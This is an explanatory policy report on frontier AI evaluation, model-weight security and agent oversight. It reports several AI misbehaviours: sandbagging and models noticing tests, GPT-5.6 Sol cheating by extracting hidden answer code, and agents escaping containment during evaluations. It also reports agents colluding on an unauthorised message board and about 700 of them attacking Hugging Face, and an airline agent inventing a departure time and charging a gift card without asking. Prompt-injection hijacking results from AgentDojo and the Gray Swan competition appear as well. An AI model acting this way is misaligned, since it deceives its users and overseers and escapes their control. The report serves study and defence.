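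A related worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model stating an intention to do this, although a few noticed the test and acted differently. Because the monitor could only find what the models wrote down, AISI also told models to underperform and tested whether it could detect this. On small models, probes that read the model's internal activity worked at every level of difficulty, while monitors that read its output did worse as tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task with tools. One likely reason is that monitors can't reliably distinguish deliberate failure from honest mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks.

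A low rate of misconduct in an obviously artificial test gives a public evaluator weak evidence. Better evidence requires realistic tests, access to the model's unedited reasoning and, for probes, access to its internals. Realistic tests are hard to build. In an April 2026 experiment, an agent in one of AISI's closed test environments worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures.

### Tasks that are too short

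METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. The curve needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Once a model completes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a few of the longest tasks. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its task set could not reliably measure anything longer.

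Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because experts have to do them first. Timing one expert on a 40-hour task takes a working week, and a fair estimate needs several.

A month later, in its pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such cases. For example, a model that solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and 20 by cheating has a success rate of 80% if the cheated tasks count as successes, 60% if they count as failures, and 75% if the evaluator excludes them. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

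METR revised its tests in November. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set has much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but they need human judges, which makes the results slower to produce and easier to dispute.

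Records of real work give lower figures than METR's earlier tests. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can handle in practice. The gap is real, but its size is uncertain because the tasks differ and OpenAI itself estimated both their length and the agents' success. A public evaluator can build its own benchmark, but it has to get workplace records from the companies.

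### Abilities that a test does not bring out

A model may also fail a test because the testers used it badly. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. In an experiment for the Trends Report, AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffolding, including its instructions and tools, and raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With AISI's best scaffolding, the model also reached a 25% success rate while processing only about 13% as much text as it needed with a non-optimised version. The model itself did not change, so an evaluator with less time would have underestimated its abilities.

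Evaluators are usually short of time. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks over 10 business days. AISI often cannot retrain the models it tests, and it gives them less computing power than they could use. In 2026 AISI found that a higher limit on computing power changed both a model's measured ability and how fast the frontier appeared to be moving. A finding that a model cannot do something therefore holds only for the time, tools and computing power the testers had. AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, 2026).

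Governments have begun to agree on methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of ten institutes completed its first shared guidance, which includes advice on elicitation, in July 2026. But the guidance covers only automated evaluations with existing tests. Its exclusions include tests of agents, tests of what models tend to do, and studies of how much models help people, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* from Australia's Department of Industry.

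### Which parts need a public body

Universities can do much of the work on metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford used published results and models that anyone could query. Researchers can also start developing methods for detecting sandbagging by using small open models. An ordinary grant would pay for either kind of work.

Predicting a large model's abilities from smaller ones is harder outside a company. It requires a series of models trained in the same way at different sizes, and only frontier developers have such a series at the frontier scale. They also have a reason to make these predictions, since they must decide what to train next. A public body could negotiate access to their results, or pay for a smaller series that universities could study.

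The case for a public body is strongest for tests that use secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks, and for comparisons between rival companies' models under the same conditions. Much of the other testing does not need a government. For example, OpenAI gave METR the unedited reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 before METR approved the final text. A government institute is better placed to refuse such terms, provided it can do so without losing access. Even then, it may not tell the public which product is dangerous. The Trends Report, for example, includes results for models it does not name.

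Public bodies also struggle to test models early enough. AISI's leaders warned the prime minister, in a letter covered by Inc. Russia (2026), that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Tests just before release come too late for risks that arise inside the company. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that risks now emerge during development, but AISI does not seek to impose requirements on developers. It can examine a model in training only if the company agrees.

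## Securing model weights, data centres and supply chains

A developer can test a model thoroughly and still lose control of it if someone copies the weights. The thief can run the model anywhere without monitoring and train away its safeguards. The second research problem in Kraprayoon's plan is how to prevent this and other attacks on the hardware and software that AI depends on.

Besides stealing model weights, attackers who break into a data centre's servers, networks or administrator accounts could read users' data or shut down the AI service. Chips run firmware, built-in software that starts before the operating system, and malicious firmware can hide from security programs that load after it. Data centres buy most of their equipment and software from suppliers, so one tampered part or faulty program can expose many companies at once.

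Weights get the most attention because they hold so much of a model's value. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief would pay only to run the model, at a cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

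### RAND's five security levels

RAND wanted companies and governments to have a shared way of judging how well a developer protects its model weights. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. Its report identifies 38 distinct ways to gain access to the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each.

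| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
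| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates and a second login step, provides much of the protection needed against amateurs. To hold off a professional at SL2, a company also needs measures such as encrypting stored weights and monitoring staff laptops. SL3 also requires protection against dishonest employees, so the company keeps the weights on a few closely watched machines, gives very few people access to them, and has researchers use a copy-resistant interface that returns the model's answers without letting anyone read the weights.

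An SL4 attacker can bribe staff, enter buildings and intercept communications, so the company has to assume that someone will get inside. Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights is a useful defence. For example, an intruder could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, copying them would take about six months, but the link could still carry about 40 replies of 500 words every second. The limit has to cover the whole data centre, because an intruder with 100 such links would finish in less than two days.

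No company can buy SL5 security off the shelf. RAND proposes, among other measures, hardware that holds the weights and releases only the model's answers. Banks use similar devices for encryption keys, but a key is tiny, whereas a frontier model's weights fill terabytes and run across many processors. Developers also can't keep the model offline, because customers expect to reach it at any time. Nor can a company test its defences against the methods of SL5 attackers, whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The people who know those methods mostly work for intelligence agencies, which is a good reason for governments to take part in the research.

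Engineers are still working out the requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first revision of a standard for AI data centres, claims only that its defences "could plausibly thwart" such an attacker.

RAND's scale is based on expert judgement. The scores for how easily each class of attacker could use each method are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The scale also covers only the theft of weights, so a company could do well on it and still be vulnerable to sabotage. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the techniques developers use to improve their models. These are harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

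Outsiders cannot easily tell which level a developer has reached, because publishing the details of its defences would help attackers. Developers' stated targets give some indication. The security standard Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was not designed to stop state-sponsored groups that specifically target the company, which are the attackers SL4 is meant to stop. That was one company's description of its own aims, and its defences may have changed since.

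### Confidential computing

Companies usually encrypt weights when storing them or sending them over a network. But a processor has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder who controls the server may then be able to read them from memory. To prevent this, RAND recommends confidential computing, in which the processor keeps the contents of memory encrypted and decrypts them only inside a protected area.

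Before handing over the weights, their owner requests a signed report from the chip showing what software it is running, a step engineers call attestation. If the report matches the approved software, the owner sends the decryption key to the protected area and the model runs there. A developer could then rent servers from a cloud company without having to trust everyone who works there.

Attestation shows which program is running, but that program may have a flaw that lets an attacker extract the weights. The owner also has to trust the chipmaker, because a faulty chip, or one that has been tampered with, could sign a false report. Someone with physical access to the server may be able to tap the connection between processor and memory, or infer secrets from the time a calculation takes. Encryption doesn't stop a customer from asking the model many questions and training a copy on the answers.

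Confidential computing would help keep the cloud company's staff from reading suppliers' quotes while the hospital's purchasing agent has them in memory. It would not stop the agent from emailing those quotes to a competitor, because the agent has permission to read them and to send email.

### Agents as insiders

Security teams usually distinguish outsiders, who have to break in, from insiders, who already have access. An agent can be both. A company may give a coding agent the same access as an engineer, including to the code that trains the company's models, but the agent also reads web pages and software written by strangers. An outsider can use that material to hijack the agent and gain its access without stealing a password.

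An agent may also exceed its permissions without any outside attacker. In summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations, according to the Center for New American Security's *Sovereign Agents*. The incidents are evidence that developers' containment can fail, but only weak evidence that an agent doing office work would try to steal weights, because these agents were working on hacking tasks, which reward finding a way through defences.

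Some protections against human insiders don't carry over to AI agents. A background check reveals nothing about an agent, and the threat of prison is unlikely to deter it. A rule that two people must approve any access to the weights loses much of its value if copies of one model fill both roles, because the same hidden instruction could work on both. Limits on permissions and outgoing data still work, since they don't depend on the insider's motives.

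### Two American bodies and a British laboratory

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Companies in many industries already use such centres to warn each other about attacks. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI-ISAC in collaboration with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. AI companies would probably exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert businesses and infrastructure operators.

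The centre did not exist in February 2026, when Cybersecurity Dive reported that agencies were still circulating a draft memo and that Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could not give a date. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that in November a US task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

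It is also unclear how much a new centre would add. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centres, although IT-ISAC is one of them and so has an interest in the answer. Six months before the Action Plan, CISA (2025) had already published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information on AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The strongest reason for a separate centre is that attacks on AI developers could affect every industry that uses their models.

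The second American body, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, is further along. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form it and required the Treasury to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA. The order also set up classified testing of models' hacking abilities. Gold Eagle launched on July 14, 12 days late, and AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

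Gold Eagle handles reports of software vulnerabilities, many of them now found with AI. Its software checks the reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Qualifying reports open a case in VINCE, CISA's platform for coordinating disclosure, so that the software's maker can prepare a fix. Government and industry engineers decide which flaws to fix first. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the project will use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to search for flaws.

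The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun taking in vulnerabilities, but did not say how many it had helped to fix. It also said the project used existing authorities and resources, with no sign of a dedicated budget. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials declined to name the companies involved. Without names or results, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the clearinghouse works.

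Gold Eagle is part of an AI security order, but its role in protecting model weights is limited. It can help an AI developer whose data centre runs the same faulty software as a bank or power company. It does not set security levels for developers, watch for dishonest employees or develop the hardware that SL5 requires.

The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research is closer to what Kraprayoon has in mind, because it pays for research. The British government announced it in November 2024 with £8.22 million in initial funding and invited companies to contribute. Its partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The laboratory is operating and brings academics together with people who know how state attackers work. But its initial funding was about 1% of the budget that RAND assumes an SL5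 attacker could spend on a single operation.

### What companies can't fix alone

AI companies have strong reasons to protect their weights, since a thief could sell access to a copy without having paid to train it. But they may spend too little on security, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on outsiders, such as hospitals that criminals attack with the stolen model. Liability or a binding security standard would change this, but sharing information does not.

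Competition makes the problem worse, because strict isolation slows researchers down and a company that adopts it alone may fall behind its rivals. Each company might accept the delay if its rivals had to as well. Companies could agree on a common standard, but a government can check compliance and is less likely than they are to ignore violations.

A chipmaker has little reason to design SL5 hardware unless it expects enough buyers, but developers can't order hardware that nobody has designed. Government could help by being the first customer. The Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, but only for military and intelligence use. If the Pentagon bought equipment that met those standards, commercial developers could later buy it too, probably at a lower price.

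The case for joint work is clearest for shared software. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into many commercial products, and CISA and industry needed months to find and fix the affected software. Thousands of companies benefited from the tool, but none had enough reason to pay for checking it. If 20 companies now scan the same code with AI, they may spend 20 times as much as necessary and overwhelm its volunteer maintainers with duplicate reports. Gold Eagle addresses this duplication.

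Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes similar work by the Linux Foundation and the Open Secure AI Alliance. A government adds most where it knows something that companies don't, such as which flaws foreign agencies are exploiting, or where it can reach operators that no industry group covers. CISA may be the natural agency to reach those operators. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a proposal to give AI that legal status and make CISA responsible for helping to protect models and data centres.

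### The risks of sharing vulnerabilities

A list of unpatched flaws is valuable to attackers, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each organisation that learns of a flaw has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it before a fix is ready, the chance of a leak is about 2.5% when five organisations know and about 63% when 200 do. Telling the software's maker first and everyone else once there is a patch is therefore safer, and is how coordinated disclosure normally works. The drawback is that operators do not know they are at risk in the meantime, when some could have protected themselves, for example by disconnecting the affected system.

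A leak may come from the government itself. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some systems offline in November 2026 after an intruder gained access. The CIA and FBI had also been breached recently. Bracken does not report that any of these incidents involved Gold Eagle, whose cases go through VINCE, a system developed by Carnegie Mellon University. But companies will probably consider these breaches when deciding whether to report their weaknesses to the Treasury.

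Companies also worry about what the government will do with the information. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that banks submitting vulnerabilities to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury manages the clearinghouse, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is a Treasury bureau, so a national bank might reasonably wonder whether its regulator will see what it submits.

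The main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits over the threat information they share. Congress has kept it in force through short extensions. One ran to January 30, 2026, according to FDD (2026), and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* gave September 30 as the next expiry date. In November the law was again close to lapsing. With such short extensions, a company's lawyers can hardly promise that a programme lasting several years will keep its protection.

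Face-to-face discussion has become riskier too. The Department of Homeland Security has replaced the council through which infrastructure companies used to talk to the government. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new charter omits the old liability protections, which had let executives discuss incidents candidly. For AI developers, this matters most when they discuss an attempted theft of weights. Describing a break-in may embarrass the company, alarm investors and reveal how its defences work, whereas a flaw in someone else's software is fairly easy to report.

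Better legal protection would bring in more reports, but Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that most private organisations and the US government lack the basic processes to act on them. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had oversold Gold Eagle, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful to a rural hospital with one technician and 50 warnings a week, although the technician would still need time to install the patches.

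## Testing and overseeing autonomous agents

Protecting a data centre does not control what an agent does with access it already has. The third research problem in Kraprayoon's plan is preparing for a world with many such agents. A tester can judge most chatbot answers by reading them. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back, so the tester also needs to know which steps it took, whether it stayed within its limits, whether an outsider could take control of it, and how it behaves around other agents.

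### The wrong credit card

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. For four of the benchmarks, they also used a language model to search the logs, which record what each agent did at each step. They found behaviour that could not be seen from the scores, such as some agents using the wrong credit card to book a flight.

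Scoring agents only on success or failure hides how harmful their failures are. On web tasks, an agent that leaks the user's card details during a failed attempt gets zero, the same score as one that declines to answer. High scores can also be misleading. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online instead of working them out.

An agent can also misbehave during a test and still get full marks. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) analyses a conversation in which a simulated airline customer asks to move a trip to the next day, on the cheapest economy flight. The agent makes the change and earns the maximum score, but in the process it gives the customer a made-up departure time and offers a form of payment that the airline's policy does not allow for flight changes. When that payment fails, it charges a gift card without asking again.

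The hospital's purchasing agent could go wrong in similar ways.

| What to measure | A possible failure |
|---|---|
| Result | The agent orders the wrong gloves |
| Steps taken | It orders the right gloves but invents a delivery date |
| Limits respected | It splits an order to avoid the approval threshold |
| Consistency | It orders correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, with the same stock |
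| Resistance to hijacking | It obeys instructions hidden in a supplier's email |
| Behaviour among agents | It joins other hospitals' agents in a rush that empties the supplier's warehouse |

### Consistency and faulty tests

Customers need an agent to succeed every time, so some benchmarks repeat each task. In τ-bench Airline, an agent serves simulated customers under a written airline policy. The benchmark's pass^5 measure is the proportion of tasks on which the agent would succeed five times out of five. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time.

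To estimate pass^5, testers often run an agent more than five times on a task and calculate the share of possible groups of five runs that contain no failure. If the agent succeeds in eight runs out of ten, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain no failure, so its estimated pass^5 on that task is 22%.

A low score may also result from errors in the benchmark. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench Airline, found by reading logs from 13 models. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

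The agents almost never passed the faulty tasks consistently. An average of 20.8% on all 50 tasks is about 10.4 passes, and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks is 10, so nearly all the passes came from the sound tasks. However, the researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them.

They also studied 13 of the sound tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are now old, but an airline that compared them on the main score alone would have missed this difference. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page now lists consistency, predictability, robustness and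 safety alongside accuracy.

### Reading the logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so an unexpected shortcut is not necessarily a sign of ability just because it produces the right result. If an agent passes by copying an answer left in a file, a buyer learns little about how it would perform in a workplace without that file.

Logs can run to millions of words, so evaluators usually have another language model search them. The accuracy required depends on the purpose of the search. Suppose 10,000 logs include five in which an agent deleted a customer's database. A search that flags 50 logs, including all five, is useful because a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms. A search that flags only two logs, both correctly, misses three of the deletions. An evaluator who wants to know how much a behavior affects an agent's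 success has to limit both false alarms and misses, and should check the model's labels against human ones.

Outsiders often lack the most informative part of an agent's log, the model's unedited reasoning, which may reveal what the agent was trying to do. Frontier companies typically do not show it to users. Companies also have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and customers' privacy. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. A government institute or a private assessor could receive logs on these terms, but only if the company agrees or the law compels it.

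Oversight during use is harder still. A person who reads the log the next day can't reverse a payment, so actions that are hard to undo must be checked beforehand. The hospital could require approval for any new bank account, whatever the size of the order, and have a program add up related orders so that splitting them no longer avoids the threshold. Requiring approval for every order would defeat the purpose of buying an agent, and busy staff might start approving orders without reading them.

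### From 11% to 81%

NIST's early work on hijacking shows how much a security score depends on the attacks in the test. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of one model, Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces developed at ETH Zurich. In each test, the attacker tried to hijack an agent doing a legitimate task, such as handling a user's email, and succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

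The strongest attack already in AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. Testers from NIST and UK AISI then developed attacks specifically for this model, the strongest of which worked 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one random set of office tasks and measured success on another, so the attacks were not fitted to the tasks behind the 81% figure. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which simulated banking, travel and a workplace chat service.

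Both figures describe the same model. It had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor, so anyone who relied on that result would have thought it fairly safe. The figures don't show how often criminals hijacked real agents at the time, or how well current models would do. A benchmark that keeps the same attacks for years will increasingly measure whether developers have prepared for those attacks.

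An average success rate can also hide which attacks are dangerous. NIST's testers separated the results for five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom. The average was 57%, but rates varied widely between tasks. Running a malicious program was among the worst because it had a high success rate and its effects could spread to the rest of the computer.

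### The red-teaming competition

Public competitions bring in more attackers than an institute can employ. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, organised one in late 2025 with UK AISI and several frontier developers, and CAISI helped with the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models.

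The organisers built 41 scenarios. Eighteen involved agents that used tools for work such as shopping, health care or finance, 15 coding agents, and eight agents that operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In most scenarios, a participant had to make the agent perform a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final message to the user. The second condition matters because few users read the full record of an agent's actions. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the final message.

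The participants succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once. Their attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). More capable models were only slightly harder to hijack.

These percentages depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and they succeeded in about 3% of attempts but about 13% of the 67,634 submissions. The comparison between models is also imperfect, because the organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others, and because participants chose which of the anonymised models to attack. A few skilled people probably had a large influence on the results.

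Participants could see the conversation before they attacked and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to discover or guess much of this, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over a longer exchange.

After a red-teaming competition, researchers tried the successful attacks on other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which had beaten the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A company with a weak model could therefore learn a lot from attacks on its rivals' models. But the organisers gave each company only the attacks on its own model and on open-weight models. UK AISI and CAISI received the full set, so they can look for weaknesses that several companies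 share without passing one company's data to another.

This is a good argument for public involvement, although that doesn't require a full consortium. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition, co-wrote the research paper with staff from both institutes. Companies that help design a test know their own systems well, but the drawback is that they also have an interest in which weaknesses it covers.

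Gray Swan has since repeated the competition with new scenarios and newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. New rounds keep the attacks current, but a change in the success rate between rounds could come from better models, harder scenarios or different participants. To measure progress, the organisers would have to reuse some scenarios and test older models with new attacks.

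### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker who can send one malicious email can usually send 25. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all 25 fail is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. The attacker therefore has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 12% | 39% |
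| 5% | 40% | 72% | 99.4% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 89% | over 99.9% |

The top and bottom rows use the lowest and highest rates from the competition, but they are not forecasts for those models, because real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that misses one kind of disguise may miss it every time, and if it does notice, sending the same message again may achieve nothing.

In NIST's early tests, the average success rate across the five malicious tasks rose from 57% to 80% when testers made 25 attempts at each task instead of one. If every task had started with a 57% chance and all attempts had been independent, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded on all five. The actual result means that some tasks remained much harder than others, even after many attempts. Applying the average rate to every task can therefore greatly exaggerate the risk from repeated attempts.

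A buyer needs the success rate for each harmful action, both for a single attempt and for as many attempts as an attacker could realistically make. The buyer can influence the number of attempts. For instance, a hospital could block a supplier's messages after one suspicious instruction, though an attacker with many email addresses could get around this.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Agents also work in languages that American and British testers may not speak. In 2025 the international network of government institutes tested agents in English and eight other languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led a separate set on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) dates the first results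 to July 2025.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the full report, describes 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. In some, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless but a file contained an attacker's instructions. A third kind could go wrong by accident, as when a user asked the agent to email someone but two contacts had the same name. The agent passed a task like this if it asked which contact the user meant or found another safe way to finish the job. It failed if it simply refused, because an agent that refuses everything is useless even though it does no harm.

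The participants tested two unnamed models as agents. Two other models marked the results, followed by people. The institutes cared more about improving their methods than about the scores. For example, they replaced tools simulated by a language model with handwritten ones, because the simulated tools could give different answers to the same request. The new tools made the languages easier to compare but were less realistic, because they only imitated actions such as sending money.

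The marking has two weaknesses. The human markers could consult the models' verdicts, which may have made the two agree more often than they would have independently. The developer of one of the marking models also claimed support only for English, so if that model disagreed with a Telugu speaker about a Telugu conversation, the cause might be the model's poor Telugu. Even so, the exercise used native speakers of nine languages with a mandate to test AI, which no single institute had.

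The network (NAAIMES) wrote its July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to split a benchmark into three separate parts: two to five questions for early experiments, 70 to 80% for improving the instructions and settings, and 20 to 30% for the final score. Otherwise, an evaluator may tune the settings to particular questions and report a score that the model could not repeat on new ones.

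With a small benchmark, this leaves few questions for the final score. If 22 of 100 questions remain, each is worth about 4.5 percentage points. The guidance therefore calls the percentages a rule of thumb and also recommends repeating trials and reporting uncertainty.

The guidance does not cover tests of agents or attempts to defeat safeguards, but much of its advice would still help, such as keeping complete logs and cutting off internet access unless the task needs it. It refers evaluators to other sources for problems specific to agents, such as how reliable they are, how to design their scaffolding and how to configure the closed environment they run in. AISI announced in its report on the network's Seoul meeting that future guidance would focus particularly on agents. Until then, two institutes could follow the shared advice closely and still get different results for the same agent.

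### Agents in groups

Even careful testing of agents one at a time can miss problems that arise only when many act together. For example, ten hospitals might each use a purchasing agent that orders an extra 1,000 boxes of gloves when the supplier's stock falls below 20,000. If stock drops to 19,000, one agent's order leaves plenty for the other hospitals, but orders from all ten leave only 9,000 boxes, and every agent then detects a much worse shortage.

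In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

METR's own investigation, reported in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

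That distinction affects the remedy, because storing the answers more securely would do little about agents that attack other systems to learn how they will be scored. OpenAI published its own report, but a company has an obvious interest in how the public interprets its agents' motives, so a second analysis by outsiders adds credibility. But outsiders need access to do this well. Hugging Face could study what happened on its own servers, but it had no independent way to see the agents' reasoning or the instructions OpenAI had given them.

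The incident also weakens the common assumption in agent testing that copies of an agent running in parallel give independent results. If the copies can share what they have learned, an evaluator may learn much less from 1,200 runs than from 1,200 independent ones. Evaluators should therefore test the barriers between agents as well as the barrier around the whole group.

UK AISI has given agents live internet access in 122 runs. Live tests are more realistic than offline ones because they include the websites and strangers that agents encounter in normal use. They are also more dangerous, since a mistake can affect people who never agreed to take part, so the evaluator needs to limit what the agents can reach and be able to stop them quickly.

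### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

Tests can show that an agent needs limits, but other organisations have to recognise and enforce those limits. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme that CAISI launched in February 2026 to help agents and online services work together safely. The programme supports industry-led standards, including American leadership in international standards bodies. It also supports open-source protocols, the shared rules agents use to communicate with other software, and includes research on agent security and identity. NIST planned to work with NSF and other agencies.

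Identity concerns which agent is making a request and on whose behalf, while authorisation concerns what that agent may do. A supplier might confirm that a message comes from a hospital's purchasing agent and still need to know whether the agent may open a new account. With a shared standard, the hospital could state those limits once, in a form that every supplier's software can read. This would not prevent hijacking, since a hijacked agent keeps its genuine identity, but narrow permissions would reduce the damage.

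NIST started by inviting comments on agent security until March 9 and on a paper about identity and authorisation until April 2. CAISI also scheduled discussions with the finance, health care and education sectors for April. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the identity work may lead to a demonstration of how existing methods for managing access could apply to agents. None of this is binding, although regulators and government buyers often adopt NIST's recommendations.

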